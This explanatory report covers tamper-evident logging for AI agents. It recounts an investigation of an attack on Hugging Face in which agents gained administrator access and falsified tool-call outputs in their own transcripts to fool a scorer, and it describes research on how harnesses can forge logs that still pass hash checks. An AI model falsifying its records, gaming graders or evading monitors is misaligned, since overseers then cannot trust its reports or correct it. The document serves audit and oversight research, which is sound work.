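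The investigators at first received about 80 transcripts and part of the message board. They asked for more and got the board's 1.2 million entries, many of them fragments of files, and about 200 further transcripts. OpenAI had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators, and then OpenAI, checked this selection and found that it covered about 30% of the agents' activity. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, using a simple search for any agent that had used the main board. These overlapped with the earlier ones and brought the total to about 1,300.

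Wijk and colleagues then tested whether the new set was complete. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and had an AI system search the set for the action that produced each one. It found the exact action for 93 and the likely author of another six. They concluded that the set included the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity and captured a bit over 90% of that activity. Some of the activity had been lost when the agents' computing environments reset.

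However, OpenAI supplied both the board's entries and the transcripts, and the test could not reveal an agent that took part in the attack without posting on the board.

The transcripts also lacked the time of each action, one of the most basic fields in Priya's entry. They gave only approximate start and finish times for each agent, and OpenAI stated that it could not reconstruct the action times with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each from the others. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. This is accurate enough to establish the course of a day, but not always which of two agents acted first.

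More seriously, some agents had falsified the record of their own actions. In at least 96 transcripts, over 7% of the total, the investigators found tool calls that the transcript did not record accurately. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The agents' reasoning suggests that they hoped to convince the scorer that they had solved their tasks legitimately. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, and the agents left traces in the transcripts while preparing them. The investigators found no subtle or large-scale falsification but could not rule it out, because an agent that hid its actions well would leave less evidence.

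OpenAI's report is more reassuring. It states that none of the attempts OpenAI observed to manipulate records of tool calls affected the logs its graders or monitors use. Wijk and colleagues write that agents altered outputs in the transcripts the investigators received. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use logs other than those transcripts. But the investigators guessed that if OpenAI had used a grading model, it would have read transcripts like theirs. They had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and neither document resolves the difference.

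Agents could also have changed or deleted messages on the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because by the 19th they had gained administrator access to the system that held it. The investigators think this is unlikely, because they had earlier seen agents try and fail to delete messages, and they saw little reason for agents to do it.

Nobody could have read all the transcripts. Many ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that models process. At two million tokens each, a low guess, 1,300 transcripts would take one person about 65 working years to read. The investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. The model made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. It was also one of the two models in the attack, where it ran about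 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying, but they are not confident they would have.

The public saw far less of the agents' reasoning than the investigators did. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of it word for word, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published version, citing intellectual property. OpenAI could also remove any other non-public information. The investigators were allowed to say whether there were any important removals that they could not mention, and they reported that there were none. OpenAI's own report contains essentially no verbatim reasoning, according to *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Readers therefore have little material for checking the investigators' account of what the agents were trying to do.

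METR accepted no fee from OpenAI, although the investigators used about $400,000 of free computing credits. METR also depends on good relationships with AI companies, and the investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators. They write that this concern influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Gujarat's auditors worked for plants that could replace them the next year, whereas an AI company that dislikes an investigation can refuse to have any.

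## Sealing a log so that later changes show

Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that OpenAI's agents had altered the message board before OpenAI copied it, but they could only infer this from how the agents had behaved. A cryptographic seal, which exposes later changes to a record, might have let them check. Most seals for logs rely on hash functions.

### Fingerprints and chains

A hash function turns a digital record of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash or fingerprint. One common function, SHA-256, produces 64 characters whether the record is one line or a million. Anyone can compute a hash quickly, and the same record always gives the same hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different records with the same hash, so if someone changes a single digit of a record, its hash will change.

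A hash chain links the entries of a log by the formula

h_i = H(h_(i−1) ‖ e_i)

Here e_i is the entry in position i, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining the previous hash to the new entry before hashing. The chain starts from a fixed value such as zero.

You can check a toy version by hand. Suppose Priya's agent makes payments of £12, £40, £25 and £31. The function multiplies the previous hash by three, adds the payment and keeps the last two digits. The first hash is 12, so the second is 3 × 12 + 40 = 76. The third is 3 × 76 + 25 = 253, which becomes 53. A manager later changes the second payment from £40 to £20.

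| Entry | Original payment | Original hash | Payment after the edit | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £12 | 12 | £12 | 12 |
| 2 | £40 | 76 | £20 | 56 |
| 3 | £25 | 53 | £25 | 93 |
| 4 | £31 | 90 | £31 | 10 |

If the manager changes only the payment, an auditor who recomputes the second hash gets 56, while the log still has 76. If he corrects that hash as well, the third one won't match when the auditor recomputes it. The toy function would be useless in practice, because a payment of £140 gives the same hash as one of £40.

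A manager who controls the whole log can replace every hash from the edit onwards. If he stores 12, 56, 93 and 10, the chain passes every check. He can also delete the last payment, because the remaining three entries, with hashes 12, 76 and 53, still form a valid chain.

*BioFirewall* (Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) describes software that screens plans for editing the human genome, including plans made by AI agents, and acknowledges two weaknesses in the software's log. The log is a hash chain, but the same administrator controls the log and the program that verifies it. The chain therefore exposes accidental damage and tampering by people without administrator rights, but not a rewrite by the administrator. The software can also mix a secret key into the hashes, so that someone who can write to the log but lacks the key can't recompute the chain. This doesn't help if the person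 with a reason to cheat holds the key.

### A witness outside the company

The remedy is to give an outsider the number of entries and the latest hash. If Priya's firm has told its client that the log has four entries and the latest hash is 90, the manager's rewritten chain won't match, because its last hash is 10. The shortened chain won't match either, because it has only three entries. If the log has since grown to six entries, the client knows from the count to compare the fourth hash. The client stores only a few characters and doesn't need to see any payments.

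The witness must be someone the manager can't overrule, and must receive the hash before the manager changes the log. Entries added after the latest hash was sent have no protection. If OpenAI had chained the messages on the agents' board and sent the latest hash to an outsider every hour, the investigators could have checked whether any message had been changed, up to the last hash sent before the agents gained administrator access.

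A digital signature establishes who made the deposit. The signer uses a private key that nobody else should have, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft standard for agents' logs, makes signatures optional. It was circulated through the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical rules. Such drafts last at most six months, and this one was due to expire on 29 September 2026.

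A firm that signs its log can still rewrite it and sign the new version. But if it has already signed "four entries, 90" for its client and later signs "four entries, 10" for a court, the client can produce the earlier statement, and the firm will find it hard to claim that the client invented it.

The witness can also certify the date. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) wanted a digital equivalent of a laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make tampering hard to hide. A service could keep a dated copy of every document, but it would see private papers, need a lot of storage and might lose some of the copies. If the client sends only a hash, and the service adds the date and signs it, the service never sees the document and doesn't need to store anything.

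The service might still sign a false date for a friend. Haber and Stornetta therefore had each certificate include details of the previous request, and had the service tell each client who came next. Anyone who doubts Priya's certificate can ask the next client for theirs, which must contain her hash. To back-date a document to Monday, the service would have to insert it among certificates that other people already hold. It could still prepare a long chain of fake certificates and hope that the person checking gives up before reaching the end.

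Haber and Stornetta's other scheme has no central service. The document's hash determines, in effect at random, which clients must witness and sign it. If half of all clients would lie and the scheme requires 30 witnesses, a forger would have to try about 2^30, or a billion, versions of the document before finding one whose witnesses would all lie.

Even an accurate timestamp dates only the document. Haber and Stornetta accept it as evidence that nobody has back-dated the document, but not that its author wrote it promptly. Suppose a worker in Lakshmi's village asks for work on 1 April, and an official enters the request on 20 May and dates it 20 May. The timestamp would be accurate but would not reveal the seven-week delay that could have entitled her to an unemployment allowance.

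### Finding one entry among a million

To check an early entry in a hash chain against the latest hash, an auditor needs every later entry. This is slow for a long log and reveals many entries unrelated to the dispute. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, solved the problem with hash trees, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle had earlier used for a directory of encryption keys.

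In a Merkle tree, a computer hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until one hash, the root, remains. With entries A, B, C and D, it combines A's hash with B's and C's with D's, then combines the two results into the root. To prove that C is in the log, the log's keeper gives the auditor C, D's hash and the combined hash of A and B. The auditor hashes C, combines the result with D's hash, combines that with the hash for A and B, and checks whether the final hash matches the root that the witness holds.

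This membership proof took two hashes for a log of four entries. Each doubling of the log adds one hash, so a proof for a log of N entries needs about log₂ N hashes. For a million entries, or about 2^20, that is about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

Bayer and colleagues suggested printing each day's root in a newspaper advertisement. Libraries would keep the newspaper on microfilm, so a forger would have to alter copies in many places. Bayer and colleagues still preferred a chain for records such as laboratory notebooks, where the exact order of entries matters.

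A hash function that is safe today may not be safe in 20 years, because computers become faster and mathematicians find flaws. The owner of a sealed record can renew its protection by using a stronger method to seal the record together with its old certificate before anyone breaks the old method. The 1991 paper had recommended renewing only the certificate. Bayer and colleagues corrected this because someone who later learned to find two documents with the same hash could attach the old certificate to a different document.

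The log's keeper may also be dishonest from the start. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a system designed for this case. A membership proof shows that an entry is in some version of the log, but the keeper may have several. The system therefore adds an incremental proof, which shows that today's log contains everything in yesterday's, in the same places. Both proofs are short. In a log of 80 million events, a membership proof took 3 kilobytes, while a hash chain might have needed 800 megabytes to prove the same thing.

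Somebody still has to ask for the proofs. Crosby and Wallach point out that if the keeper knows nobody will check an entry, he can change it undetected. They also assume that at least one auditor is incorruptible, which would not have held for the auditors Gujarat's factories hired.

### Testing the seals layer by layer

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a prototype for AI agents and tested what each layer of protection added. They generated an artificial log of 10,000 agent actions and tampered with it at ten positions, including the last two. They edited, deleted and reordered entries, and created forks, in which two copies of a log begin the same way but continue differently. The table gives the number of positions, out of ten, at which the system detected the tampering.

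| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | Chain, tree and outside anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited entry | 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Deleted entry | 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Changed order | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Fork | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The chain missed edits and deletions only at the last entry. Each entry in the chain stores the hash of the one before it, so no entry stores the hash of the last one. The tree caught these changes because it fixed the hashes of all 100 entries in a batch when the batch was complete.

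These perfect scores depend on the attacker leaving the seals alone. An administrator who changes an entry can hide the change by rebuilding both the chain and the tree, unless someone outside holds the root. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that if an intruder cuts off the end of a log, detecting it requires copies kept elsewhere. They also chose the attacks themselves and ran each tampering test once, so the results confirm that the design works as intended but don't estimate how often it would catch real tampering.

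A firm can also fork a log, which means giving different readers different versions of it. Suppose it shows its client a log in which Priya approved a payment, and shows a regulator one in which nobody did. Both copies have the same first 50 entries and valid hashes throughout, so checking either copy alone reveals no error. The client and the regulator can discover the fork only if they compare their copies, or if the firm has published a root hash that both can see.

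The Flight Recorder publishes its roots on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together so that no single party can easily rewrite it. Each root includes the previous one, so a missing batch is detectable. Each deposit contains only hashes, not log entries. For 100,000 actions in batches of 100, Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate the cost at $6,885 on Ethereum's main blockchain but $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. An agent that takes one action a second would fill a batch in 100 seconds, so an intruder could alter at most about the last 100 seconds of history without contradicting a published root. Batches of 1,000 would cost a tenth as much but let an intruder alter about the last 17 minutes.

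Many firms don't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues think a chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is sufficient for internal audits. Two companies that already trust the same timestamping service may find it simpler and cheaper than a blockchain. A blockchain is most useful when the companies are in dispute and never agreed on a witness. But it stores only the roots, so if a firm loses the log, the blockchain can prove that the log existed but can't restore it. A firm can also deposit roots late, and the blockchain doesn't help with this unless somebody is watching for late deposits.

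Bindschaedler and colleagues take a limit from work that Schneier and Kelsey published in 1999. Once an intruder fully controls the computer that writes the log, a seal can protect the entries from before the break-in but cannot guarantee that new entries are true. This protection is useful to an honest company that is hacked, because it can still rely on the earlier entries. But if the company is the one being audited and wants to deceive, it has controlled the computer since the first entry, so the seal cannot guarantee that any of the entries are true.

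### Published seals for private logs

Some people discussing AI safety online have suggested that AI companies seal their agents' logs so that others can check them later. A company would keep the logs private and regularly publish a commitment, a short hash that fixes the contents without revealing them. After an incident, it would release the relevant entries and prove that they belonged to the log it had committed to at the time.

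This would have helped the investigators of the attack on Hugging Face, who had to estimate when each action took place. If OpenAI had committed to each agent's log once a minute as the agent worked, the commitments would have shown the minute each entry was added. The investigators could also have checked whether anybody had edited the transcripts between July and their visit.

One objection is that the commitments themselves reveal how a company operates. If it publishes one hash for each agent's run, competitors can count how many agents it uses and how quickly that number is growing. They can also see whether activity falls when employees go home, which would suggest how much the agents depend on people. The company could hide this by mixing in hashes of random text, or by publishing one commitment every 50 milliseconds whether or not anything has happened. At 32 bytes each, the resulting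 1,728,000 commitments a day would fill only about 55 megabytes.

Companies may still worry that the hashes reveal information they haven't thought of, or that someone will eventually break the hash function. A more immediate risk is that an outsider could guess an entry's contents. If he knows that an entry reads "paid Hollis Printing" followed by an amount, he can hash the entry with every likely amount until the result matches the published hash. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and keeping the number secret until it discloses the entry.

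Selective opening is harder to prevent. The company could open the entry in which an agent asked permission to use a password, but not the next one, in which an employee refused. The opened entry would pass every check. Fortune (2026) notes that AI companies already decide which of their failures matter and what the public should know about them. A commitment alone would leave that decision with the companies. Like Milgrom's salesman, they couldn't misreport their data but could choose what to show.

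The Flight Recorder encrypts each entry with a separate key, so an auditor investigating three actions out of a thousand can receive the keys to those three entries without being able to read the rest. Bindschaedler and colleagues say this works for a cooperative audit. But a court that obtains the key from which the software derives all the keys for a batch can read the whole batch.

An outsider could limit selective opening by picking positions in the log at random and asking the company to open those entries. He would see any refusal and could count it against the company. But he needs to know how many entries there are, and commitments made at fixed intervals hide that number. A company that wants to conceal its activity from competitors would therefore have to give the count to an auditor in confidence. Otherwise, nobody outside the company could tell how many entries it had left unopened.

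### Evidence from the chip

These seals protect an entry only after it reaches the log. Hardware attestation instead provides evidence about the software that writes the entry. When the harness starts, a processor with this feature hashes the program and signs the result with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. A client compares the signed hash with the hash of a published version whose code independent programmers have examined. If the two match, and the published version logs every tool call, the client has some reason to believe the harness did too.

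Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence (TRACE) is an open specification for such records. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that OPAQUE, a company that sells secure computing services, developed it with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation, which supports open software projects, announced it would govern the specification. A TRACE record links the computing environment, the software that ran, the policies in force, the types of data and the tools an agent used. TRACE relies on an AMD technology that encrypts a program's memory, so the cloud company's administrators can't read that memory.

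OPAQUE's chief executive told Infosecurity Magazine that widespread use of TRACE would make it possible to prove what agents "actually did". That claim is too broad, because attestation can establish that a particular harness was running with policy P-7 loaded, but not that the policy was sensible or that the harness had no flaws. OPAQUE cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason to adopt TRACE, because a written policy doesn't prove which controls were in force. That is a fair criticism of written policies, but if the agents escaped through a weakness in the approved software, the chip would still have correctly certified that the approved software was running.

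An agent may also act through a route that the attested harness doesn't cover, and a company can run a second agent on an ordinary computer without attestation. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest attesting the gateway through which the agent makes its tool calls, which would make the log harder to bypass. They have not built this, and they warn that someone might steal the attestation key or find a channel outside the protected area.

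The client also has to trust the chip's manufacturer to have designed it well and guarded its keys, and the programmers who examined the published code to have been competent. Crosby and Wallach add that trusted hardware has to withstand an attacker with complete physical access to it. A bank that rents a cloud computer mainly needs protection from the cloud company's staff, but a regulator investigating an AI company may be relying on chips in that company's own building, where the company could physically tamper with them.

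### A false entry with a perfect seal

Suppose the field assistant in Lakshmi's village types "six days, ₹1,800" for a week when she stayed at home. The software immediately adds the entry to a hash chain, a service timestamps it, and the ministry prints the root in the next day's newspaper. In 2040, anyone could prove that nobody has altered the entry, but it was false when he typed it. The seal also preserves honest mistakes. If he typed four days when she worked six, he would have to correct it in a new entry, because changing the old one would break the chain.

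A seal on the transcripts that agents falsified during the attack on Hugging Face would likewise have protected the false output.

Like early publication, early sealing forces a firm to commit to an account of events before it knows what other evidence exists. But a firm that configures its harness in advance not to record certain actions doesn't need to react quickly.

A seal also cannot reveal that an entry was never written. Zhao proved this for signed and chained logs, and adding a Merkle tree and a published root doesn't change it. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their recorder does not try to guarantee completeness.

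## An independent record of what an AI agent did

A seal cannot show that an entry was never written, so an auditor who wants to find omissions needs another account of the same events. The mail gateway supplied one in the example of the fourth email, but that example involved no agent. Dai and colleagues built an independent record of what working agents did and measured what it revealed that the agents' own logs did not. They call a log supported only by its writer "hearsay", after the courtroom rule that a party's word about its own conduct does not prove it. Their paper is a preprint, and they designed the tests themselves.

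### What agent software keeps

Dai and colleagues surveyed sixteen open-source frameworks for running coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept a log to which the software only added entries, and one of these also computed a checksum, a kind of fingerprint, over its log. The other thirteen kept no such log.

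A language model made these sixteen judgements about outside checking and had to cite the file and line behind each one. A model from another company gave the same judgement on fifteen and partial credit on the last. People did not recheck any of the sixteen. They rechecked 33 of the survey's other judgements and agreed with 26 (79%), just under the 80% that Dai and colleagues had required in advance. The survey left out products whose code is not public, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and those may keep better records.

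One of the sixteen, SWE-agent, lost information without interference. It accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor its own request. In 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the saved logs lacked 37 of the model's 412 tool calls, and 19 of the 28 logs had a gap. SWE-agent had rejected 21 of the missing calls because they came in groups and 14 because they contained an input it did not accept. Dai and colleagues could not explain the other two.

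SWE-agent did not carry out the calls it rejected, so these gaps concern only what the agent tried to do, which can still matter. If Priya's agent had asked in one reply to open the invoice, the purchase order and a colleague's salary file, a harness like this would have refused all three, and nobody reading the log would know it had asked for the salary file. Only 33 of 365 unaltered logs from several harnesses would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

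Dai and colleagues also made aider, a harness, write false logs and protect them with a hash chain. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced, claiming that every test had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because aider had computed it over the false logs.

### What a reader can tell from the log alone

Dai and colleagues tested whether a careful reader would still notice that something is wrong. They ran five harnesses on fourteen programming tasks, each of which contained a fault to find and fix. Every harness attempted every task twice, for at most seven minutes, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 as the agent's model. Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro then read the resulting 140 logs. These models also received the output of the failing test before the run and the changes to the code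 at the end, neither of which the harness had written.

For a separate test, a script altered 115 of the logs, each by removing one entry, changing one, or adding one for something that never happened. Readers judged the altered and unaltered versions in separate sessions. People did smaller versions of both tasks, and the table gives their majority verdicts.

| Reader | Named the fault, with the log | Named the fault, from the final code alone | Altered logs flagged | Unaltered logs wrongly flagged |
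|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 17% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 14% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 3% | 49% | 20% |
| People | 79% (11 of 14 runs) | not tested | 37% | 10% |

The logs clearly helped readers work out what had gone wrong, but readers were much worse at judging how far to trust them. Even Claude, which overstated the support for its citations least, claimed that 87% of them rested on more than the agent's own words, when under the mechanical rule only 69% did. That rule was generous because it counted tool results that the harness had filed, and only 16% to 22% of the models' citations rested on something the harness had not written. Before repeating the test on runs with GPT-5.5, Dai and colleagues predicted that Claude would overstate its support by at least 10 percentage points, and it did so by 30.

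Gemini caught 85% of the altered logs but also flagged many honest ones. If an auditor had 1,000 logs and someone had altered 20 of them, Gemini would flag about 17 of the altered logs and about 410 honest ones at these rates, so only one warning in 25 would be right. Claude would raise about 50 false alarms but miss half of the altered logs. The people would miss more than Claude and raise nearly twice as many false alarms.

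These figures apply to careful forgeries, and readers would probably catch more of the clumsy ones. Dai and colleagues improved their script until Claude, shown both versions of a log side by side, could pick the altered one only 58% of the time, a rate they could not distinguish from guessing. DeepSeek was right 61% of the time, slightly better than chance.

The false logs from aider were a more direct test because the harness wrote them falsely from the start. Claude and DeepSeek had to say whether each log was a faithful account of the run. Claude rejected 5 of 13 honest logs and 7 of the 14 with a missing reply, so it could hardly tell them apart. It rejected all 14 with the invented sentence, perhaps because that sentence mentioned tests whose output was not in the log. DeepSeek rejected 11 of the 14 logs with the invented sentence, but also 11 of the 14 honest ones. When Dai and colleagues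 instead asked Claude only what had happened in the run, it quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report every time.

### Writing and comparing a second record

The harness can write anything in its own log, but it has to send requests to a model and act on a computer. Dai and colleagues recorded the agent's work at both points, using software the harness did not control.

All traffic between the harness and the model had to pass through a proxy, which copied every request and reply. On the computer itself, another program recorded every process that started and every file that changed. Both wrote to a database that allowed new rows but not changes or deletions. The database linked its rows in a hash chain, and a public service timestamped the latest row. A third program copied the harness's log as the harness wrote it, so that any later edit would show.

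To compare the two accounts, software first splits the harness's log into units. A unit is one piece of text from the model, the inputs to one tool call, or the result of one call. The software then reconciles the units in both directions. In this invented example, the harness has falsified its log of Priya's payment:

| Independent record | Harness's log | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Open Hollis Printing's invoice | Open Hollis Printing's invoice | Match |
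| Open the salary file | No entry | Omission |
| Pay £1,240 | Pay £1,420 | Changed entry |
| No entry | "I checked the purchase order" | Invented entry |

The software searches the log for each unit in the independent record and finds that the salary file is missing from the log. It also searches the independent record for each unit in the log and finds no match for "Pay £1,420" or the claim about the purchase order. A search in only one direction would miss either the omission or the invention.

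The match must be exact, so the software needs a set of rules, 15 to 26 lines of code long, for each log format. It also needs exemptions, because a harness may legitimately write some text itself, such as an error message. The exemptions depend on where text appears in the log, not on its wording, because a harness designed to deceive could copy exempt wording.

Nobody has to judge which account sounds more convincing. This is an advantage because when Dai and colleagues only gave models the independent record along with the log, the models named the fault about as often as before. They mostly cited the parts of the record that contained the agent's own words.

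Recording on the computer as well as at the proxy guards against a harness that gives the model false results. Dai and colleagues had a harness replace the output of a failed test with a passing result before it reached the model or the log. The proxy recorded the false result too, because the harness sent it to the model. But the computer had separately recorded the test's exit code, a number that a program returns to indicate success or failure. The exit code exposed the false result in all 11 runs where the harness hid a failure, and it raised no alarm in 14 ordinary runs.

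### How much the comparison found

The comparison found all 14 missing replies and all 14 invented sentences in the 28 false logs from aider. This was an easy test because Dai and colleagues knew in advance what was false.

A harder test used logs from runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the agent's model. The rules for splitting logs into units had been written without using that model. A script altered 115 of these logs, and the software read each one without access to the original. It found 109 of the alterations: 43 of 44 omissions, all 28 changed entries, and 38 of 43 invented entries.

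The number of unaltered logs that the software wrongly flagged is open to dispute. When a run ends, the last tool result often isn't sent back to the model, so the proxy has no copy and the software reports the result as invented. Before reading the new logs, Dai and colleagues had exempted this case for only one log format. With only the exemptions named beforehand, the software flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered logs. After reading the logs, they extended the exemption to two more formats and added another exemption, which reduced the number to 4. A revised rule for aider then reduced it to 1.

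Each of these exemptions has a sensible reason, but anyone who writes exemptions after seeing the false alarms can eliminate most of those alarms. A company that produces 10,000 logs a day would get about 90 false alarms at the lowest rate and about 3,200 at the highest, and people who receive 3,200 a day will soon stop looking at them.

Dai and colleagues therefore fixed all the rules and exemptions in advance and ran three harnesses 84 more times with GPT-5.5. This time the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. The reverse check, which searches for invented or changed entries, flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs. The search for omissions correctly flagged 15 of them, because these SWE-agent logs were missing tool calls.

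This is the most convincing result in the paper. Zero false alarms in 84 logs is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5%, at 95% confidence. The reverse check was strict enough to flag mismatches. When Dai and colleagues compared 199 unaltered logs with the independent record of a different task, it flagged every one.

They later ran the other two harnesses under the same rules. The reverse check flagged none of 56 unaltered logs, and the comparison found 52 of 56 alterations. The 52 depends on a change they made afterwards to how the software read one harness's database. The scoring method they had fixed in advance would have given 47.

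Dai and colleagues also gave a language model the checking rules, asked it to write false entries that would pass, and fixed a weakness this exposed.

Keeping the independent record took fairly little storage and time. It needs about 1.08 times as much storage as the logs it checks, although the prototype used 2.78 times as much because two harnesses rewrite their whole log at every step. Sending a call through the proxy added about a thousandth of a second.

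### What the independent record cannot settle

Dai and colleagues tested agents only on programming tasks, and each agent worked for seven minutes or less. They did not test an agent that spends a week handling a firm's correspondence, or one that hands parts of its job to other agents. Either would produce longer and messier records.

Their isolation would also be hard to copy. During the runs with GPT-5.5, the harness could reach the outside world only through the proxy to the model. An agent that does office work also needs to reach a mail server, a bank and various websites. Each of these is another route by which the agent can act, and each needs its own recorder. An action taken through an unrecorded route will appear in the independent record only if it leaves a trace on the model's side or on the agent's computer.

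Even on a recorded route, some of the content is missing. The record of the agent's computer includes the exit code of the last program but not its output, so a harness could change details of that output without detection as long as a successful run still appeared successful. If the model falsely claims to have checked a purchase order, the independent record will confirm that it made the claim, not that the claim is true.

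The most important assumption is that the operator, the party that runs the computers and keeps the independent record, is honest. The harness was the suspect in these tests, but a regulator investigating a company would usually suspect the operator, which could rewrite both accounts to agree. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their record would then prove nothing unless an outside party held a copy.

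For the 84 runs with GPT-5.5, the model's provider had stored its own copy of all 708 calls, and every copy was identical to the proxy's. With the other two harnesses, which receive the model's replies piece by piece, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls. Those copies also matched, but about a quarter of the calls had no record other than the operator's.

In the July attack on Hugging Face, the company that ran the agents had also made the models, so no separate provider could have held a copy. Some agents had also falsified their own transcripts, and the agents had gained administrator access to the system that held their message board. An independent record would have exposed the false results only if it had captured the true results and the agents could not reach it.

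### What else an auditor needs

Even if the independent record is sound and agrees with the log, an auditor may be unable to say who was at fault. *Auditable Agents* divides what an audit needs into five dimensions.

The auditor must be able to reconstruct each relevant action (action recoverability). A log that records a database query, but not what the agent asked for or received, fails this test. The log must also cover the steps around the action (lifecycle coverage). If an agent's first email was blocked and a person approved a reworded version, the final email alone is misleading. The record needs the fields required to check whether an action followed a stated rule (policy checkability). The auditor should be able to trace an action back through every agent and person who passed on the task (responsibility attribution). The record also needs protection against later changes (evidence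 integrity).

*Auditable Agents* proposes a measure for action recoverability, the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. This share cannot be calculated from the log alone. If a log lists 40 of the 50 payments the bank made on the agent's instructions, it has captured 80% of them, but someone without the bank's list would assume it had captured them all. The paper recognises a similar difficulty with lifecycle coverage, because a missing approval step may mean that nobody approved the action or that nobody recorded the approval. It suggests that software could mark the start and end of each phase, but a harness that omits a phase can also omit its markers.

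Its scale for evidence integrity has the same gap. The scale runs from no protection, through add-only and hash-chained logs, to signed logs, so a harness that signs a log missing half the actions would get the top grade.

An independent record supplies the missing total and may add fields that the harness left out, but it helps less with establishing who was responsible. *Auditable Agents* describes Aegis, a program that inspects each tool call before it runs and then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. Aegis typically added 8.3 milliseconds per call. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It also signed a record of each decision, but the record included only the agent that made the call and its session, not the chain of people and agents behind the call.

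### When the logs are missing

Sometimes an auditor has neither a log nor an independent record. For example, several agents may write parts of a report, and someone may then paste it into another system that removes every note of who wrote what. *Auditable Agents* reports experiments with a method called implicit execution tracing. As each agent writes, the method slightly shifts the odds of particular words according to a secret key. An auditor who has the keys can look for the resulting patterns in the finished text.

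In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the text, measured in tokens, to the right agent and recovered most of the order in which the agents contributed. When the researchers removed every mark of the agents' identities, it attributed only 22% to 24% correctly. Other methods were correct for at most 4%, but an auditor who relied on this one would still blame the wrong agent about three times in four.

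The method also has to be in place before the agents write anything. It can suggest which agent wrote a sentence about a payment, but not whether that agent made the payment or had permission to. *Auditable Agents* therefore treats it as a last resort, not a replacement for logs. The paper's evidence comes from tools its own researchers built, and they have not yet carried out a complete audit of a single system. Reconstructing a record afterwards is much harder than keeping one, so it makes sense to decide who will keep it before anything goes wrong.

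### Who could keep the independent record

Zhao recommends that anyone who deploys an agent name an independent writer for each class of important action and routinely reconcile that writer's record with the agent's log. Possible writers differ in whom they are independent of and how much they can observe.

| Keeper | Independence | Coverage | Privacy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Good, unless the provider is itself under audit | All requests to its model and the replies, but not whether the harness acted on them | Poor, because it receives whatever the agent reads to the model | Low, since the calls already pass through it |
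| Mail or payment gateway | Good if an outside company runs it, weaker if the firm does | Every email or payment that passes through it, and nothing else | Fairly good, since it already handles this information | Low where a gateway exists |
| Affected third party | Usually good, though it may have its own interest in the outcome | Only what reached its own systems or accounts | Its own records may have to go to an auditor | Falls on someone who did not choose to use the agent |
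| Embedded evaluator | Depends on who appoints, pays and can remove the evaluator | Potentially everything the company's agents do | Poor without strict limits on access | High, because it needs staff and equipment |

A model provider sees more of what the agent did than any other record keeper outside the firm. For Priya's payment, it would hold her instruction, the agent's stated reason and the request to pay £1,240. It would also hold the bank's reply, but only as the harness passed it on. A firm that runs a freely available model on its own computers has no outside provider. Dai and colleagues collected the provider's copies within 24 hours, but a dispute over an invoice may begin months later, so the provider would have to keep the copies until then.

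Keeping them that long would mean storing a lot of private material. A provider might avoid this by keeping only a fingerprint, or hash, of each call while the firm keeps the full text. An auditor could then hash the firm's copies and compare the results with the provider's fingerprints. A fingerprint without a match would show that a call was missing from the firm's copies, but not what the call contained. Nobody has tried this with agents' logs. It would require the firm's copies to match the provider's exactly, as they did in the tests.

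A payment gateway has the opposite strengths. The bank has no record of why Priya's agent paid Hollis Printing, but for its own purposes it records whether the money left the account. Zhao would limit the record to the fields needed to decide whether an action followed the policy, and would restrict who can see them and for how long. For emails, these fields might be the recipient, the time and the attachment's fingerprint.

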